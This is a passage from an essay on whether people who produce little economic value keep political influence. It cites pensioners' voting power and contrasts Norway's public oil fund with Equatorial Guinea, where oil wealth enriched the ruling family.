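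Pensioners give more reason for hope than viruses do. They do little paid work, yet they vote, and democracies spend heavily on them. But pensions also have the support of workers, whom the economy still needs, because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

Oil has already given some governments great wealth that takes few workers to produce. Norway put much of its oil money into a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per person. Equatorial Guinea's oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa by output per person, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family became very rich. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969. Equatorial Guinea's president had ruled for more than a decade when large-scale production began in the 1990s, and he is still in power.
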